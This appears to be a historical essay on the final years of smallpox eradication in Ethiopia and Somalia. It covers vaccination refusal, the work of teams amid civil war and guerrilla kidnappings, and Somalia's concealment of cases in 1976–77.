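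Gojam, Gonder and Welo, the three central highland provinces, had 18% of the country's recorded cases in 1971 and 73% in 1975. The programme had moved much of its staff there, yet the provinces recorded more cases in 1974 and 1975 than in 1973. Extra workers were of limited use where villagers refused vaccination or fighting kept the teams out.

### Refusal and variolation

In much of the south, people sought out the vaccinators. They left notes on the trails asking for visits to villages 40 or 50 kilometres away, and some villages invented outbreaks to make a team come. The Amhara, most of the population in the central provinces, were much less willing to be vaccinated. Bourne, in the Global Health Chronicles interview, explains that the adults who made the decisions had usually had smallpox, knew they could not catch it again, and worried more about other diseases. They would generally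 let the team vaccinate their children. There were also religious objections. Volunteers told the Peace Corps that people in the northern mountains regarded smallpox as a punishment from God, and that some priests had villagers chase the health workers away.

People's conditions for accepting vaccination differed from village to village. Some accepted it only on the wrist, where they were used to variolation, and others only from a jet injector, which fired vaccine through the skin without a needle. Some wanted medicine for other complaints first. It could take weeks of "inducement and cajoling" to vaccinate half of an infected village. When a village refused entirely, Bourne vaccinated the villages around it, so the outbreak continued there but was less likely to spread.

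Other methods were harsher. During the famine, Robert Steinglass, a volunteer in Welo, gave grain to people who accepted vaccination, an offer that hungry people could hardly refuse. He and his Ethiopian colleagues vaccinated 1,000 people a day, and he thought they would have managed about 20 without the grain. Some health workers used soldiers, and Scott Porterfield, another volunteer, saw one break a man's foot with a rifle. Porterfield was appalled and began learning local customs instead. The WHO history describes the persuasion at length but does not mention vaccination by force in Ethiopia. The volunteers' testimony is an important correction to it, though it is unclear how common force was.

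Variolation competed with vaccination. In Ethiopia the head of a household usually performed it on the family when smallpox appeared nearby, so it caused more cases where the virus was already spreading. The programme attributed more than 3,000 cases to it in 1971, or 12% of that year's total, and 7.3% of cases over the whole campaign. These figures include only people who developed a rash over the body. Many more had only a sore where the smallpox material was inserted.

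But variolation also protected people. Among 98,878 members of infected households whom the programme recorded between 1971 and 1974, 4,432 were immune from variolation and 5,716 from vaccination. A father who variolated his children during an outbreak protected them by the only means he trusted, but he also exposed his neighbours to smallpox.

### Famine, fuel and helicopters

In September 1973 the programme found only 71 cases, and its staff hoped to finish within a year. That autumn, drought in the east and north-east turned into a famine that killed an estimated 200,000 people. Families left Welo, which still had smallpox, for provinces that no longer did, and in November the teams recorded 542 cases. The teams asked relief workers handing out food to report cases and vaccinate.

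Neighbouring countries sent help in early 1974. The French territory sent 46 people with 20 vehicles and three helicopters for six weeks, and they searched up to 300 kilometres inside Ethiopia. Kenyan teams worked in the south. Twelve Sudanese under Abdul Gadir El Sid, who would later trace the Mandeelo group in Somalia, took two months to drive about 250 kilometres through western Gojam. They built bridges, cleared the road with long knives, and sold blankets to get Ethiopian money for food. They vaccinated about 20,000 people and found no smallpox.

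Fuel became a problem as the civil disorder grew. Armed convoys brought petrol from the coast until June 1975, when the destruction of a major bridge cut the route. John Phillips, a United Nations official in Addis Ababa, arranged with the French government and an oil company to bring petrol by train from Djibouti. Trucks and a chartered aircraft carried it to the provinces. The government also gave the programme access to a stock of aviation fuel in the capital, which kept its helicopters flying.

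The staff had wanted helicopters since 1973, but aid agencies and the Ethiopian army had not responded to their appeals. In June 1974 the US Surgeon General found $220,000 to lease two, and flights began in mid-November. A helicopter dropped a team in a remote area and collected it seven to ten days later. Flying cost about $250 an hour, so the grant would have paid for at most 880 hours. At highland altitudes a helicopter could carry only three passengers, and heavy trucks had to haul drums of fuel to depots in advance because its range was short. Petrus Koswara, the WHO adviser who planned the operation in Welo, died of a heart attack at 43 after weeks of exhausting field work there.

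The flights turned up fewer outbreaks than the staff had expected, which suggested that the unsearched highlands were not full of smallpox. Resistance to vaccination was also weaker than before in many places, which the staff attributed partly to the drama of arriving by air. De Quadros recalled that a priest threw a live grenade at one helicopter to defend the village against "heretics", destroying the aircraft. A bullet through the fuel line set another on fire and forced it down, and a third got lost, ran out of fuel and was missing for two days. Nobody was hurt, though some pilots went home within days of arriving. After the revolution the government at first banned private flights, then let the programme continue if each aircraft carried an army officer. De Quadros said in memoir excerpts printed in PAHO's *Immunization Newsletter* (2014) that the officers proved useful as interpreters.

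### Waiting for Asia

To send more staff and money to Ethiopia earlier, WHO would have had to take them from other programmes. Until 1975 it gave priority to India and Bangladesh, which had the far deadlier variola major. India had its last case in May 1975 and Bangladesh in October. The choice probably saved many lives in Asia, but it delayed the expansion of the Ethiopian programme until after the revolution had begun.

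In July 1975 Henderson and the Ethiopian staff planned an expansion to 85 Ethiopian surveillance officers, 16 WHO advisers and up to 1,200 temporary workers, with four helicopters instead of two. The new government declared the programme a top priority. It was also sending 60,000 students into the countryside to teach reading, and let some of them search for cases and vaccinate in their home districts. By then the American and Austrian volunteers had left for their own safety, and Ethiopians had taken over many of the senior posts. De Quadros called this "the best phase of the programme". The money for the expansion arrived in the same months, so it is hard to separate the effect of local leadership from that of having ten times as many people.

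The Ethiopian programme was still short of money in early 1976. In February Henderson wrote that WHO could not fund it beyond April or May. The United States contributed $3 million in May.

In 1975 the programme also began to count active outbreaks, as the Asian programmes did. An outbreak stayed on the list until an epidemiologist had returned after the required six weeks and confirmed that transmission had stopped. Managers could see from the list where to send people, which a yearly total of cases did not show. In late July 1975 the 131 active outbreaks formed 13 clusters covering little more than 1% of the country.

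The count had errors in both directions. Some outbreaks in Gojam, Shewa and Gonder had probably ended but stayed on the list because fighting prevented anyone from going back to check. Others were missing because nobody could get in to find them. Gonder reported no cases from July to December 1975. In January 1976 fighting eased in an awraja that had been closed for nearly a year, and search teams found that smallpox had been spreading there all along. Further searches found 24 more outbreaks 120 kilometres to the north, where a travelling musician had brought the disease in December. Gonder's active outbreaks rose from 16 at the end of April to 33 at the end of May, although the campaign was doing better than before.

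The expansion created new problems. By early 1976 the helicopters were flying eight to ten hours a day, which exceeded safe limits. Supplies reached the field late, and the handling of temporary workers' pay was breaking down. In northern Hararge, Henderson found five outbreaks of chickenpox that inexperienced staff had recorded as smallpox. The four members of the March 1976 task force were Yemane Tekeste as programme director, de Quadros as chairman, the head of helicopter operations and a WHO finance officer. This membership suggests that the programme's leaders saw transport and payment as the main weaknesses.

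| End of month, 1976 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active outbreaks in Ethiopia | 42 | 52 | 27 | 27 | 43 | 35 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

More staff made the biggest difference to containment. Teams could now stay at an outbreak until it was over, which had been impossible when two people on foot had to cover half a province. Local recruits could often travel where strangers could not. Gojam, the province where smallpox was hardest to eliminate, had its last case at the end of March, after armed guards had begun to accompany the teams. The last case in the highlands came on 5 July. But extra funding could not give teams access to areas closed by fighting, and progress in the final months depended heavily on when the fighting eased.

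### The outbreak at Dimo

In the summer of 1976 the worst flood in decades on the Shebele river washed out roads, crossings and airstrips in the Ogaden. South of the river, in Bale, fighting between the army and guerrillas kept the teams out until the middle of July. On 22 July a team reached Dimo, a small nomad village, and found smallpox. The first patient had fallen ill on 5 June, so the outbreak had gone unnoticed for almost seven weeks. Henderson put Dimo more than two and a half days' walk from the nearest market, so market searches like those in the highlands would easily have missed it.

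The team began vaccinating immediately. Sixteen people caught the disease in all, and nine of them had undergone variolation. The last was a three-year-old girl, Amina Salat, who fell ill on 9 August, 18 days after the team arrived. She had received both variolation and vaccine while already incubating the disease.

The staff did not believe they had finished, so they kept a search team in every awraja, offered a reward for reporting a case, and enlisted the farmers' associations that the revolution had created. Weeks passed without another case. WHO planned a press conference for the end of October to announce that ten weeks had gone by since what looked like the last smallpox case in the world, and television crews flew to Dimo to film the village and the girl. In late September a cable from Mogadishu reported smallpox in the Somali capital.

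## Working in territory held by rebels and armies

The team that found the outbreak at Dimo in July 1976 had been waiting for a lull in the fighting south of the Shebele river. By 1973 smallpox staff were already unable to enter parts of the central highlands, where the government had no presence. In 1974 the army began to declare whole woredas, and sometimes whole awrajas, too dangerous for the teams. Elsewhere they had to travel with a security escort. Land Portal, a website on land issues, lists "chiefs, guerrillas, landowners and governments" among those the programme had to appease.

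### Staff whom the rebels knew

As a native Eritrean, Tadesse Fissehaye could contact the rebels in Eritrea, explain the programme and get their cooperation. According to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, he could then usually travel throughout the province, although government officials were shut out of large parts of it. He contained outbreaks with 487 cases in 1971 and 86 in 1972, and the last endemic case occurred in December 1972. In 1973 Eritrea had only two importations, with a total of three cases.

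The arrangement depended on one man, Tadesse, and on good timing. Searches in 1973 and 1974 found no more smallpox, and the war then closed much of the countryside. If the disease had still been spreading there in 1975, he might not have been able to reach it. The chapter doesn't record what he told the insurgents or whether they wanted anything in return.

When the programme expanded in 1975, it hired many of its new workers in their home districts. The rebels knew some of them, and these workers could sometimes search and vaccinate over wide areas where the programme could not organise operations. They ran serious risks, and in Gojam rebels killed one worker and captured another, whom the programme presumed dead. The chapter that reports this also mentions an attack that killed two Ethiopian vaccinators, probably the same incident. Neither account names the victims.

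The programme heard rumours of smallpox in a village in the Blue Nile gorge, on Gojam's southern border. The villagers were suspected of killing the members of a German expedition. A schoolboy with relatives there volunteered to investigate. While playing with the village children, he got scabs from a child who had had a rash, and a laboratory confirmed smallpox. The programme had let him collect infectious material in a place where its own staff needed armed protection.

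### The Blue Nile gorge

The gorge is one of the widest and deepest in the world, and crossing it took at least two days. Many of its people were hostile to strangers. During much of 1974 and 1975 the teams could not enter it, although four adjoining woredas in and beside it were heavily infected.

The staff tried to work around the closed area by looking for cases along the rim and vaccinating the people who lived there, much as Bourne had vaccinated the villages around one that refused. But many people on the rim refused too, and infected travellers repeatedly carried smallpox out of the gorge.

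When staff worked around a closed area, they also did not know what was happening inside it. The awraja in Gonder where smallpox spread unseen for most of 1975 was in another part of the gorge, and its outbreaks were unconnected to those in Gojam. There the teams could only wait for a lull. Waiting required no negotiation and put no staff in danger, but the virus kept spreading, and the outbreaks that the travelling musician started further north came to 140 cases.

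In early 1976, teams went into the infected parts of Gojam and Gonder with armed civil guards. Gojam was soon free of smallpox. In Gonder, the teams stopped transmission "only with difficulty", and they found and contained the last outbreak in the central provinces on 29 June.

The WHO history says that using guards contained the outbreaks in Gojam, but the guards may not deserve all the credit. It also says that teams could not travel widely in the gorge until 1977, again with guards, and by then smallpox had gone even though few people there had been vaccinated. Guarded teams probably stopped the outbreaks they could reach, and the disease probably died out by itself elsewhere. A team that arrived with armed men could also easily look like one side in a civil war, though the history doesn't describe how villagers reacted to the guards.

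### Teams from neighbouring countries

The foreign teams that came in 1974 mostly made up for Ethiopia's lack of staff. They were less useful where there was armed opposition. The French teams entered with the government's full approval, and Ethiopian staff set up their petrol depots, travelled with them and coordinated the work by radio. The Sudanese search in Gojam was useful but required a lot of labour.

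Kenya's help lasted longer. During the Ogaden war, rumours of smallpox on the Ethiopian side of the border reached searchers in Kenya's Wajir District, who crossed to investigate when it was safe. *The Completion of Global Certification*, the WHO history's chapter on the final searches, reports that the district recorded 35 rumours and that its teams could not check three of them, all three from the Ethiopian side. Kenya passed the details to Ethiopia through WHO in Geneva. Such cooperation required governments to be on reasonable terms, and those of Ethiopia and Somalia were not.

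### Kidnappings in the Ogaden

The guerrillas in the Ogaden often protected the smallpox teams. In one town they warned a team to leave because they were about to attack, and fighting broke out as the team's helicopter took off. In other towns they attacked government buildings and killed the people inside, but left the staff of the smallpox camps alone. But they also kidnapped staff and WHO advisers and took them to Somalia, where United Nations officials had to secure their release. They also drove nine of the programme's vehicles over the border.

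By 1977 the teams in Ethiopia had no known outbreaks left to fight and were checking rumours, to make sure that Dimo had been the last outbreak and that nobody had brought smallpox back from Somalia. On 7 April guerrillas near the town of Gode captured William Waugh, a Canadian who flew one of the programme's helicopters. Waugh sent a note to Ehsan Shafa of WHO, who was then in Ethiopia. He wrote that the captors wanted 40,000 Ethiopian dollars "or they will kill us". They released him four days later without getting the money.

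In May, Claudio do Amaral, a Brazilian epidemiologist with WHO, spent two days in detention in Somalia after going too close to the border to check a rumour. On 3 June he left the Ogaden town of Warder with four colleagues to check another. About 80 kilometres out, two men with sub-machine-guns opened fire and ordered them to stop. More men arrived, took everything the team had and made them lie on their backs with their arms up. They were soldiers of the WSLF. Their leader discussed the smallpox programme with do Amaral, then told him the team had no right to be in the area and that the guerrillas could release or kill them as they chose. The captors gave the team Somali clothes, goat meat and camel milk.

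When search aircraft came over the next day, do Amaral hid because he feared they would land and be captured too. On 5 June, the guerrillas held a gun to his head and told him to radio the helicopter and ask the pilot to land. He convinced them that radio contact was impossible. The leader then told him to take off his shirt so that the crew would see his white skin, but he talked his way out of that too. Late that afternoon, a vaccinator arrived from the village the team had been trying to reach and reported that the suspected case was chickenpox.

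Meanwhile four Ethiopian staff volunteered to be dropped near the site to look for the missing team. On 8 June WHO's Director-General asked Somalia's health minister for help, and the same day do Amaral met a more senior guerrilla leader, who already knew every epidemiologist's name and posting. This suggests that the WSLF had long been able to stop the programme's work but had mostly chosen not to. The guerrillas handed the team to Somali security officers on 11 June, and do Amaral flew back to Addis Ababa on 22 June. The WHO history doesn't record when the other four got home.

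The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, based in Addis Ababa, then cabled WHO that its epidemiologists were taking unacceptable risks. Isao Arita, who now ran the global programme, flew in to meet the commission's security officials. They agreed that withdrawing the epidemiologists would end the search in the Ogaden and set back the global programme. They decided that WHO and Ethiopian staff would continue with minimal activity, and drew up an emergency evacuation plan.

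The Ogaden guerrillas mined roads, a danger that vaccination teams had already met in Democratic Yemen, across the Red Sea. A land-mine there destroyed a team's vehicle in September 1971, killing four vaccinators and injuring everyone else on board. Staff in Democratic Yemen were afraid to go far from the capital, and the campaign did not reach every province until 1973.

In return, the programme got only a few more weeks of surveillance. Between April and June the Ethiopian staff investigated 168 rumours, 32 of them passed on by Somali staff, and found no smallpox. In July the Somali army invaded, and all the WHO staff had to leave. Arita and the UN officials could not have known in June how little time was left, and Somalia's epidemic was at its height just across the border.

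### Searching the Ogaden from Somalia

The Somali military would not let health staff into the occupied Ogaden, and for almost two months nobody looked for smallpox there. Arita tried and failed to work through the International Committee of the Red Cross, which was helping wounded soldiers in the area. He then met privately in Mogadishu with WHO and Somali staff who knew the region. They decided to run a search from posts on the Somali side of the border and to seek the WSLF's agreement.

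Five WHO epidemiologists took charge, among them Mohamed El Naggar, an Egyptian, and Bert van Ramshorst, a Dutchman. Several had worked in the Ogaden for the Ethiopian programme, so they had maps and knew whom to hire. Most of that programme's local workers had stayed when the Somali army came, and they were happy to have their jobs back. They searched mostly on foot and brought specimens from people with fever and a rash back to the border.

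The epidemiologists could not at first cross the border to check that the searchers had gone where they said. So each supervisor and searcher kept a daily logbook, listing the places visited and the details of every person with fever and a rash, and other staff checked the entries. At other times searchers left a coded smallpox recognition card in each village, and a second group later collected the cards.

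The searchers sent back an alarming number of rumours. They had not been paid since the Ethiopian programme stopped, and some thought they had to keep finding possible cases to keep their jobs. Over-reporting wasted effort, but it was safer than under-reporting because a searcher who needed rumours had no reason to hide a real case.

The specimens provided a check that did not depend on the searchers' honesty. WHO laboratories tested 151, half of them from El Kere, the awraja that included Dimo. Electron microscopy found a few poxvirus particles in four of them. Poxviruses include both variola, which causes smallpox, and vaccinia, the virus in the vaccine. Two of the four specimens grew vaccinia. Workers had been loosening scabs with needles already used for vaccination, which probably explains the contamination. The other two grew nothing. An epidemiologist investigated one of these cases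 and ruled out smallpox, but nobody could trace the other patient, whose specimen was taken in July 1977. Months of searching in El Kere afterwards found no smallpox.

Two chapters of the WHO history describe this operation, and they disagree on several points.

| | *Somalia and Djibouti* | *The Completion of Global Certification* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Late August 1977 | After a meeting in early September |
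| Border posts | Five | Four, at Hargeisa, Ferfer, Yet and Dolo |
| Rumours investigated | 410, from August to February | 219, by 143 searchers |
| Specimens | 151 | 151 |
| How WHO staff entered from November | On their own initiative, against diplomatic restrictions | With the WSLF's agreement, sent by messenger |

The figures for rumours may cover different periods, since the lower one seems to describe only the search run from the border. The disagreement over entry matters more. Henderson wrote the chapter on Somalia after leaving the programme, whereas the messenger came to Arita, who drafted the other chapter. Arita is therefore the better witness to the WSLF's consent, although he also had more reason to present his own operation as authorised. Both accounts could be true, because permission from the WSLF, a guerrilla movement, would not have removed the diplomatic obstacles to WHO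 staff entering Ethiopian territory under Somali occupation.

El Naggar went in with a Somali colleague in November. Local people knew him and cooperated closely. He began in El Kere and Borena, which bordered the parts of Somalia where smallpox had lasted longest and were the source of 11 of the 12 rumours that no WHO epidemiologist had yet investigated. His 20 searchers visited 33,000 houses and 300 Koranic schools. An independent check found that they had reached 94.6% of the houses, but only 51% of households knew of the reward for reporting a case. Rabie Khattab, another WHO epidemiologist, replaced him in January 1978 and extended the search to two more awrajas, with 79 searchers. Neither man found any smallpox.

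From September to December 1977, staff of the Ethiopian programme searched for cases and vaccinated people on the other side of the front, in a belt between the highlands and the occupied desert that ran from Djibouti to Kenya. They investigated 348 suspected cases, and none was smallpox. The search from Somalia ended in early March 1978, when Ethiopian forces retook the Ogaden and the Ethiopian programme took over the search there again. The commission that later certified Ethiopia relied heavily on the record of the search from Somalia.

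### Why armed groups let the teams work

The WHO history does not give the guerrillas' reasons, so these must be inferred from their actions. Neutrality is part of the explanation, even though the programme belonged to the Ethiopian government and its helicopters flew in officials to persuade villagers who resisted vaccination. Guerrillas who killed officials but spared smallpox workers in the same town clearly distinguished between them.

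Despite that distinction, the guerrillas took vehicles, tried to lure a helicopter down and demanded a ransom for a pilot. The searchers who walked through the occupied Ogaden had much less worth taking, and neither chapter mentions an attack on them.

Other armed groups in Ethiopia also seized foreigners, who fared worse than the smallpox staff. The Tigrayan People's Liberation Front (TPLF) held a British veterinary surgeon, his wife and their two small children for eight months before freeing them unconditionally in January 1977, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Hostage family flies home*. Eritrean guerrillas demanded $3 million and threatened to kill two captives if it was not paid. Time's *Rescues power of personal diplomacy* reports that they released both without payment after the father of one promised them publicity in the United States.

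Benefiting local people also helped protect a programme's staff, but mainly the local ones. *The Untold Story of a TPLF Hostage Crisis* (Eliezer 2021), an article openly hostile to the TPLF, uses declassified US embassy cables to describe a case from Tigray in 1978. TPLF fighters seized an American helicopter pilot and four Ethiopian mechanics who worked for a locust-control programme, at a time when swarms were destroying crops. Residents and church leaders, afraid of losing the programme, walked out to find the fighters and argued with them for two days. The TPLF let the mechanics go but kept the pilot for 70 days, until Sudan's government intervened.

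The smallpox campaign roughly fits this pattern. Most people in the south and east wanted vaccination, and the guerrillas there usually tolerated the vaccination teams. The teams needed guards in the Blue Nile gorge, where many people refused vaccination. But the two regions differed in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much.

Luck explains the campaign's success in closed areas better than it explains access to them. Eritrea was clear of smallpox before the war there intensified, and the disease apparently died out in parts of the gorge that nobody could reach. In 1977 the Ogaden had no surveillance for almost two months during an epidemic next door, but no outbreak took hold there. De Quadros later helped arrange truces for vaccination in Latin America, starting with a one-day truce in El Salvador in 1985 in which even the guerrillas took part. "We were lucky", he told an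 interviewer in an account that PAHO reprinted. The WHO history records no such truce in Ethiopia.

Teams gained access most reliably when they used staff whom the armed groups already knew and did work that needed little equipment. Tadesse in Eritrea, the local recruits in the highlands and the searchers in the Ogaden all worked this way. The approach was better for finding smallpox than for stopping it, since containing an outbreak meant staying for weeks and vaccinating everyone nearby. The searchers who crossed from Somalia never found an outbreak, so they never had to contain one.

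## Getting Somalia to report its cases, 1976–1977

Somalia's health officials hid smallpox for much of 1976, although they had hospitals, police and a WHO adviser to help them fight it. In Ethiopia, guerrillas and soldiers kept smallpox staff out of whole districts, but there is no account of them hiding the disease.

### Importations that almost never spread

According to *Somalia and Djibouti*, Somalia told WHO that 38 people had brought smallpox in from Ethiopia between October 1972 and February 1976. It reported further spread only once, in 1974, when four people in a single household caught the disease. By contrast, after an outbreak of 104 cases ended in February 1972, the French territory next door recorded another 13 imported cases and 14 people who caught smallpox locally.

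According to Lane's figures, 13 of 47 importations into Europe caused no further cases. At that rate, about ten of Somalia's 38 importations would have ended without spreading, but Somalia reported that 37 did. The comparison is rough, because some of the Somali patients may have travelled together and herders had fewer neighbours than Europeans. But those differences can hardly explain such a wide gap.

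The detection dates were also suspicious. WHO knew when the rash began and when the case was detected for 30 of the cases, and 20 of those had been detected within three days of the rash appearing. Even experienced doctors had trouble recognising smallpox that early, and countries with adequate surveillance usually took a week or longer to detect a case. Somalia had few people searching. In 1974 the government had moved its vaccination teams to a literacy campaign and then to drought relief. At the end of 1975 only two teams of four returned to vaccinating and searching, and they could visit less than a third of the country in a year. Some nomads also hid their sick so that other groups would not shun them.

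WHO headquarters first heard of some cases through an embassy in Mogadishu, and the government reported them only after WHO asked. Henderson wrote repeatedly to WHO's regional smallpox adviser, with copies to its adviser in Mogadishu. On 23 February 1976, after four importations in a few weeks, he warned of "a very real risk that Somalia might become epidemic". For the next six months, neither the government nor the embassy reported any cases. Henderson later conceded that WHO should have sent people to look, but its staff were busy with Ethiopia and with certifying other countries.

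Other governments had suppressed smallpox reports earlier in the 1970s. *A Chronology of Progress, 1967-1980* lists Iran from 1970 to 1972 and Iraq from 1971 to 1972 as countries that WHO wrongly classed as free of endemic smallpox as a result. Iran's epidemics spread to its neighbours and eventually to Europe.

### Five patients and a false trail

On 14 September 1976 health staff in Mogadishu took specimens from two patients. A reference laboratory in Atlanta found poxvirus in both and told WHO on 27 September. Henderson immediately cabled the staff in Mogadishu, asking them to vaccinate everyone the patients had met and to find out where each patient had been on each day from 7 to 17 days before falling ill, when they must have caught the virus. Arita took the first available flight.

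By the end of the month, five patients aged 16 to 70 were in an isolation hospital. Arita and Somali staff questioned them repeatedly. All five claimed they had lived in one of two areas of the Ethiopian Ogaden, walked to the Somali border 8 to 10 days before falling ill, and taken a bus 400 kilometres to Mogadishu. Two reportedly described other people at home with the same rash.

The story was plausible. Smallpox takes about two weeks to incubate, so people who fell ill that soon after leaving home would have caught it there. One of the two areas lay just south-west of Dimo, and guerrilla warfare had delayed the search of that province until August.

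Arita went to the border to give the details to WHO's staff on the Ethiopian side. Eight Ethiopian sanitarians, five WHO epidemiologists and 150 searchers, with helicopters and an aeroplane, then went over the area repeatedly for six months but never found the outbreak. The best available explanation was that the infected nomads had moved on before the searchers came, perhaps far into Somalia.

Public accounts soon linked the cases to Ethiopia. On 18 October 1976, *Lost smallpox?*, a short item in the New Zealand newspaper Press, placed the five cases "among nomads in Ethiopia and Somalia". In the speech that the Lasker Foundation reprinted, Henderson traced them to one of Ethiopia's last outbreaks and called their containment "rapid and thorough".

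Smallpox was already spreading within Somalia, and both the Somali programme staff and WHO's adviser in Mogadishu knew it. Henderson's later account does not make clear whether the five patients really had come from Ethiopia, were lying, or were repeating what someone had told them to say.

### Two wards

Officially, the outbreak in Mogadishu was small. The hospital had reported 20 cases by the end of October, and investigators had traced the source of infection for ten of them. In November it reported only nine, eight of them with a clear source. WHO's staff began to hope that the outbreak was ending.

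The government appeared to be making a large effort. On two nights in October, 60 programme workers and 2,000 other people, including police, searched Mogadishu house by house, and a vaccination campaign covered the whole city. In the border regions, a team of 32 with one WHO epidemiologist spent more than three weeks searching a strip 500 kilometres long, where they saw some 12,000 people in about 30 villages. They found no smallpox, and everyone denied having seen any for at least two years.

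WHO's epidemiologists had traced infections in several countries, but they could not go with Somali staff to patients' houses or question patients in the hospital. Officials rejected a proposal to pay people for reporting cases. The teams that vaccinated around each patient's home worked only by day, when most adults were out.

Meanwhile, the hospital was admitting smallpox patients to two separate parts of the building and reporting only those in one of them. The official total for 1976 was 34 cases. The hospital's unofficial register, which WHO did not see until 1978, listed more than 500, so the government had reported fewer than 7% of them.

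The register also casts doubt on the encouraging figures for November. An outbreak looks nearly finished when almost every patient has a known source. Officials who choose which cases to report can create that impression unintentionally, because the easiest patients to acknowledge are those who caught smallpox from a known case. It is unclear how the hospital chose a ward for each patient.

The hospital kept the register for its own use, so it is better evidence of concealment than anyone's recollections. It is less reliable as a count because, as far as the published account shows, laboratories did not test most of these patients, and some may have had chickenpox. Even if half of them did, the true number would still have been more than seven times the official one.

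Cases were also concealed outside Mogadishu. A regional medical officer and WHO's own adviser both verified an outbreak of 17 cases in November and December 1976, but neither reported it officially.

### Embarrassment, rivalry and secrecy

Somali health officials had criticised Ethiopia's smallpox work in the Ogaden for years, sometimes with good reason. They would have been humiliated if Somalia had become the last infected country in the world. The periodic border meetings between the two programmes had become bitter, and each side doubted the other's figures. In September 1976 the Somali staff did not believe that Ethiopia was free of smallpox. On 11 November WHO's representative in Somalia wrote that the authorities regarded the sudden reversal of the two countries' positions as "some kind of international conspiracy". They saw the arriving WHO experts as bad publicity.

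Officials also hoped to stop the outbreaks before anyone outside noticed. The disease was mild, which probably made this seem feasible. In 1977, when counting was much better, Somalia recorded 13 deaths among 3,229 cases, so a hidden outbreak of a few dozen people might well kill nobody.

Military secrecy is harder to assess. The WSLF had training camps near the border and an office in Mogadishu, and foreigners who travelled freely would have seen its fighters crossing into Ethiopia. Henderson writes that political problems inhibited surveillance and reporting. Yet in October 1976 the government let a WHO epidemiologist search the border regions, the most sensitive part of the country, while it barred others from houses in the capital. This fits an attempt to hide smallpox better than an attempt to hide guerrillas. Secrecy more clearly hindered the work in 1977, when the government banned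 the smallpox teams' radios before invading Ethiopia.

WHO's adviser in Mogadishu, who should have been a check on the ministry, helped it suppress the reports on the grounds that the problem was minor and the staff could contain it without acknowledging it. *Somalia and Djibouti* does not name the adviser or give the adviser's version, but the charge is credible because WHO was publishing it about its own employee. Somali staff had little experience of controlling outbreaks after so many years without endemic smallpox, and they could not ask for help with cases they had not reported.

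### Why the ministry sent the specimens

Somali officials had hidden smallpox for months and could have hidden the two September patients as well. Henderson points to three events that may have changed their minds.

On 30 August he had written a letter about WHO's plan to announce the last case. The Director-General wanted to make the announcement with as much publicity as possible, perhaps together with the UN Secretary-General. A copy went to Mogadishu. If smallpox in Somalia came to light after the announcement, the embarrassment would be far greater than if Somalia admitted it beforehand.

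Bert van Ramshorst, who would later help run the search of the occupied Ogaden, was working for the Ethiopian programme when he crossed into Somalia on 8 September. Border police detained him, and security officials took him to Mogadishu that night. They held him for several days before anyone told the UN's representative. WHO's adviser arranged for him to meet the health minister, who was impressed by his enthusiasm. The adviser wrote that the Somali health authorities now appreciated for the first time how much work was going on across the border. It became harder for them to believe that Ethiopia, too, was hiding smallpox.

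The third event was the appearance of smallpox in the capital, where diplomats and foreign doctors might notice it. This is the least certain part of the explanation. WHO field staff later heard that hospitals had admitted suspected cases as early as June, and if any of those patients were in Mogadishu, the disease had been there all summer.

The timing supports the first two explanations, since staff took the specimens about two weeks after Henderson's letter and a day after van Ramshorst's stay in Mogadishu ended. But no Somali official's account of the decision is known. The government now admitted that the country had smallpox but continued to hide how much.

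### Two million dollars or $350,000

WHO wanted to search the five southern regions that nobody had searched systematically. Somali and WHO staff drew up a plan that called for two more epidemiologists and ten vehicles from Kenya, at a cost of $350,000. The Director-General, Halfdan Mahler, approved the money on 11 November and told the health minister that he hoped to announce the end of smallpox in January. Three days later the minister promised to "spare no efforts". He also wrote that Somalia would not have the problem if Ethiopia had acted prudently, and he asked for $2 million.

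The complaint about Ethiopia was partly justified, since the Ethiopian programme had neglected the Ogaden until 1976 and many infected people had crossed from there into Somalia. WHO's staff considered the sum exorbitant, and it was far more than WHO then had for smallpox. The Somali government gradually allowed more access.

| Date | What the government allowed WHO's staff to do |
|---|---|
| October 1976 | Join a search of the border regions |
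| Early December 1976 | Visit each southern region for one day |
| 15 December 1976 | Visit each northern region for one day |
| After Ladnyi's visit in December | Visit the Mogadishu hospital regularly and investigate cases throughout the city |
| 21 January 1977 | Take part in a national search, to begin in late March |

The December concessions came with a visit by Ivan Ladnyi, an Assistant Director-General of WHO and later a co-author of its smallpox history, though the first came just before he arrived. The epidemiologists' one-day visits were too short to search a region, and everyone they met denied having smallpox, but the visits introduced them to the regional health officials.

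Access to the hospital and the city made more difference. Transmission in Mogadishu then fell quickly, and in January the teams began vaccinating patients' contacts and neighbours at night as well as by day. The city's last reported case was on 17 January 1977. Night searches of the whole city in January and February found no more cases, so the decline was probably real rather than another result of selective reporting.

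The minister still refused to allow a national search for less than $2 million. WHO got round his refusal in Geneva on 21 January, when Mahler, Ladnyi and other officials met privately with the Somali member of WHO's Executive Board. The board member agreed that WHO should recruit six more epidemiologists for southern Somalia, and WHO agreed to pay the $350,000 it had originally offered.

WHO won the argument over the minister's price, but in 1977 it spent $2.19 million on smallpox in Somalia, slightly more than he had demanded. That doesn't prove his figure was honest, since he may have been stalling or bargaining for whatever he could get. But his ministry knew more than WHO about how far the disease had spread, and $2 million looks much less excessive for a country with hundreds of hidden cases than for one with 34.

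The government also asked that the searchers not document cases and outbreaks from before the national search. That probably made it easier for local officials to cooperate, since they would not have to explain earlier cases. It also left a gap in the record for the start of the epidemic.

In February the government appointed a new head of its smallpox programme, Abdullahi Deria, who had just come home from studying tropical medicine. He and Ehsan Shafa of WHO began planning the search immediately. They decided to offer a reward for reporting a case, which officials had refused to offer the previous autumn. WHO's staff suspected there had been more cases than the 39 officially recorded in Mogadishu since September, but they did not expect to find many outbreaks.

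### The missing link in Kenya

On 30 January 1977 health workers in Kenya discovered smallpox in a village near the Somali border. A young man had come home from a religious school in Mogadishu and fallen ill on 26 December. He infected his sister and her three children, then went back to Somalia while still sick. Searchers failed to find him in or around Mogadishu, or in a town 80 kilometres to the north where he was thought to be in February. Hanson writes that the man had stayed in Jowhar, in the Middle Shabelle region, before he turned up in Kenya. The two accounts of his movements differ, but in both he brought the infection from Somalia.

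Arita gathered health officials from Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and Sudan in Nairobi on 15 March to coordinate the coming searches. Mogadishu had reported no cases for about two months, and each delegation hoped that transmission had stopped. A. I. Idris of Sudan disagreed. He pointed out that nobody had connected the Kenyan outbreak with the last known cases in Mogadishu, so there must have been other, undetected cases.

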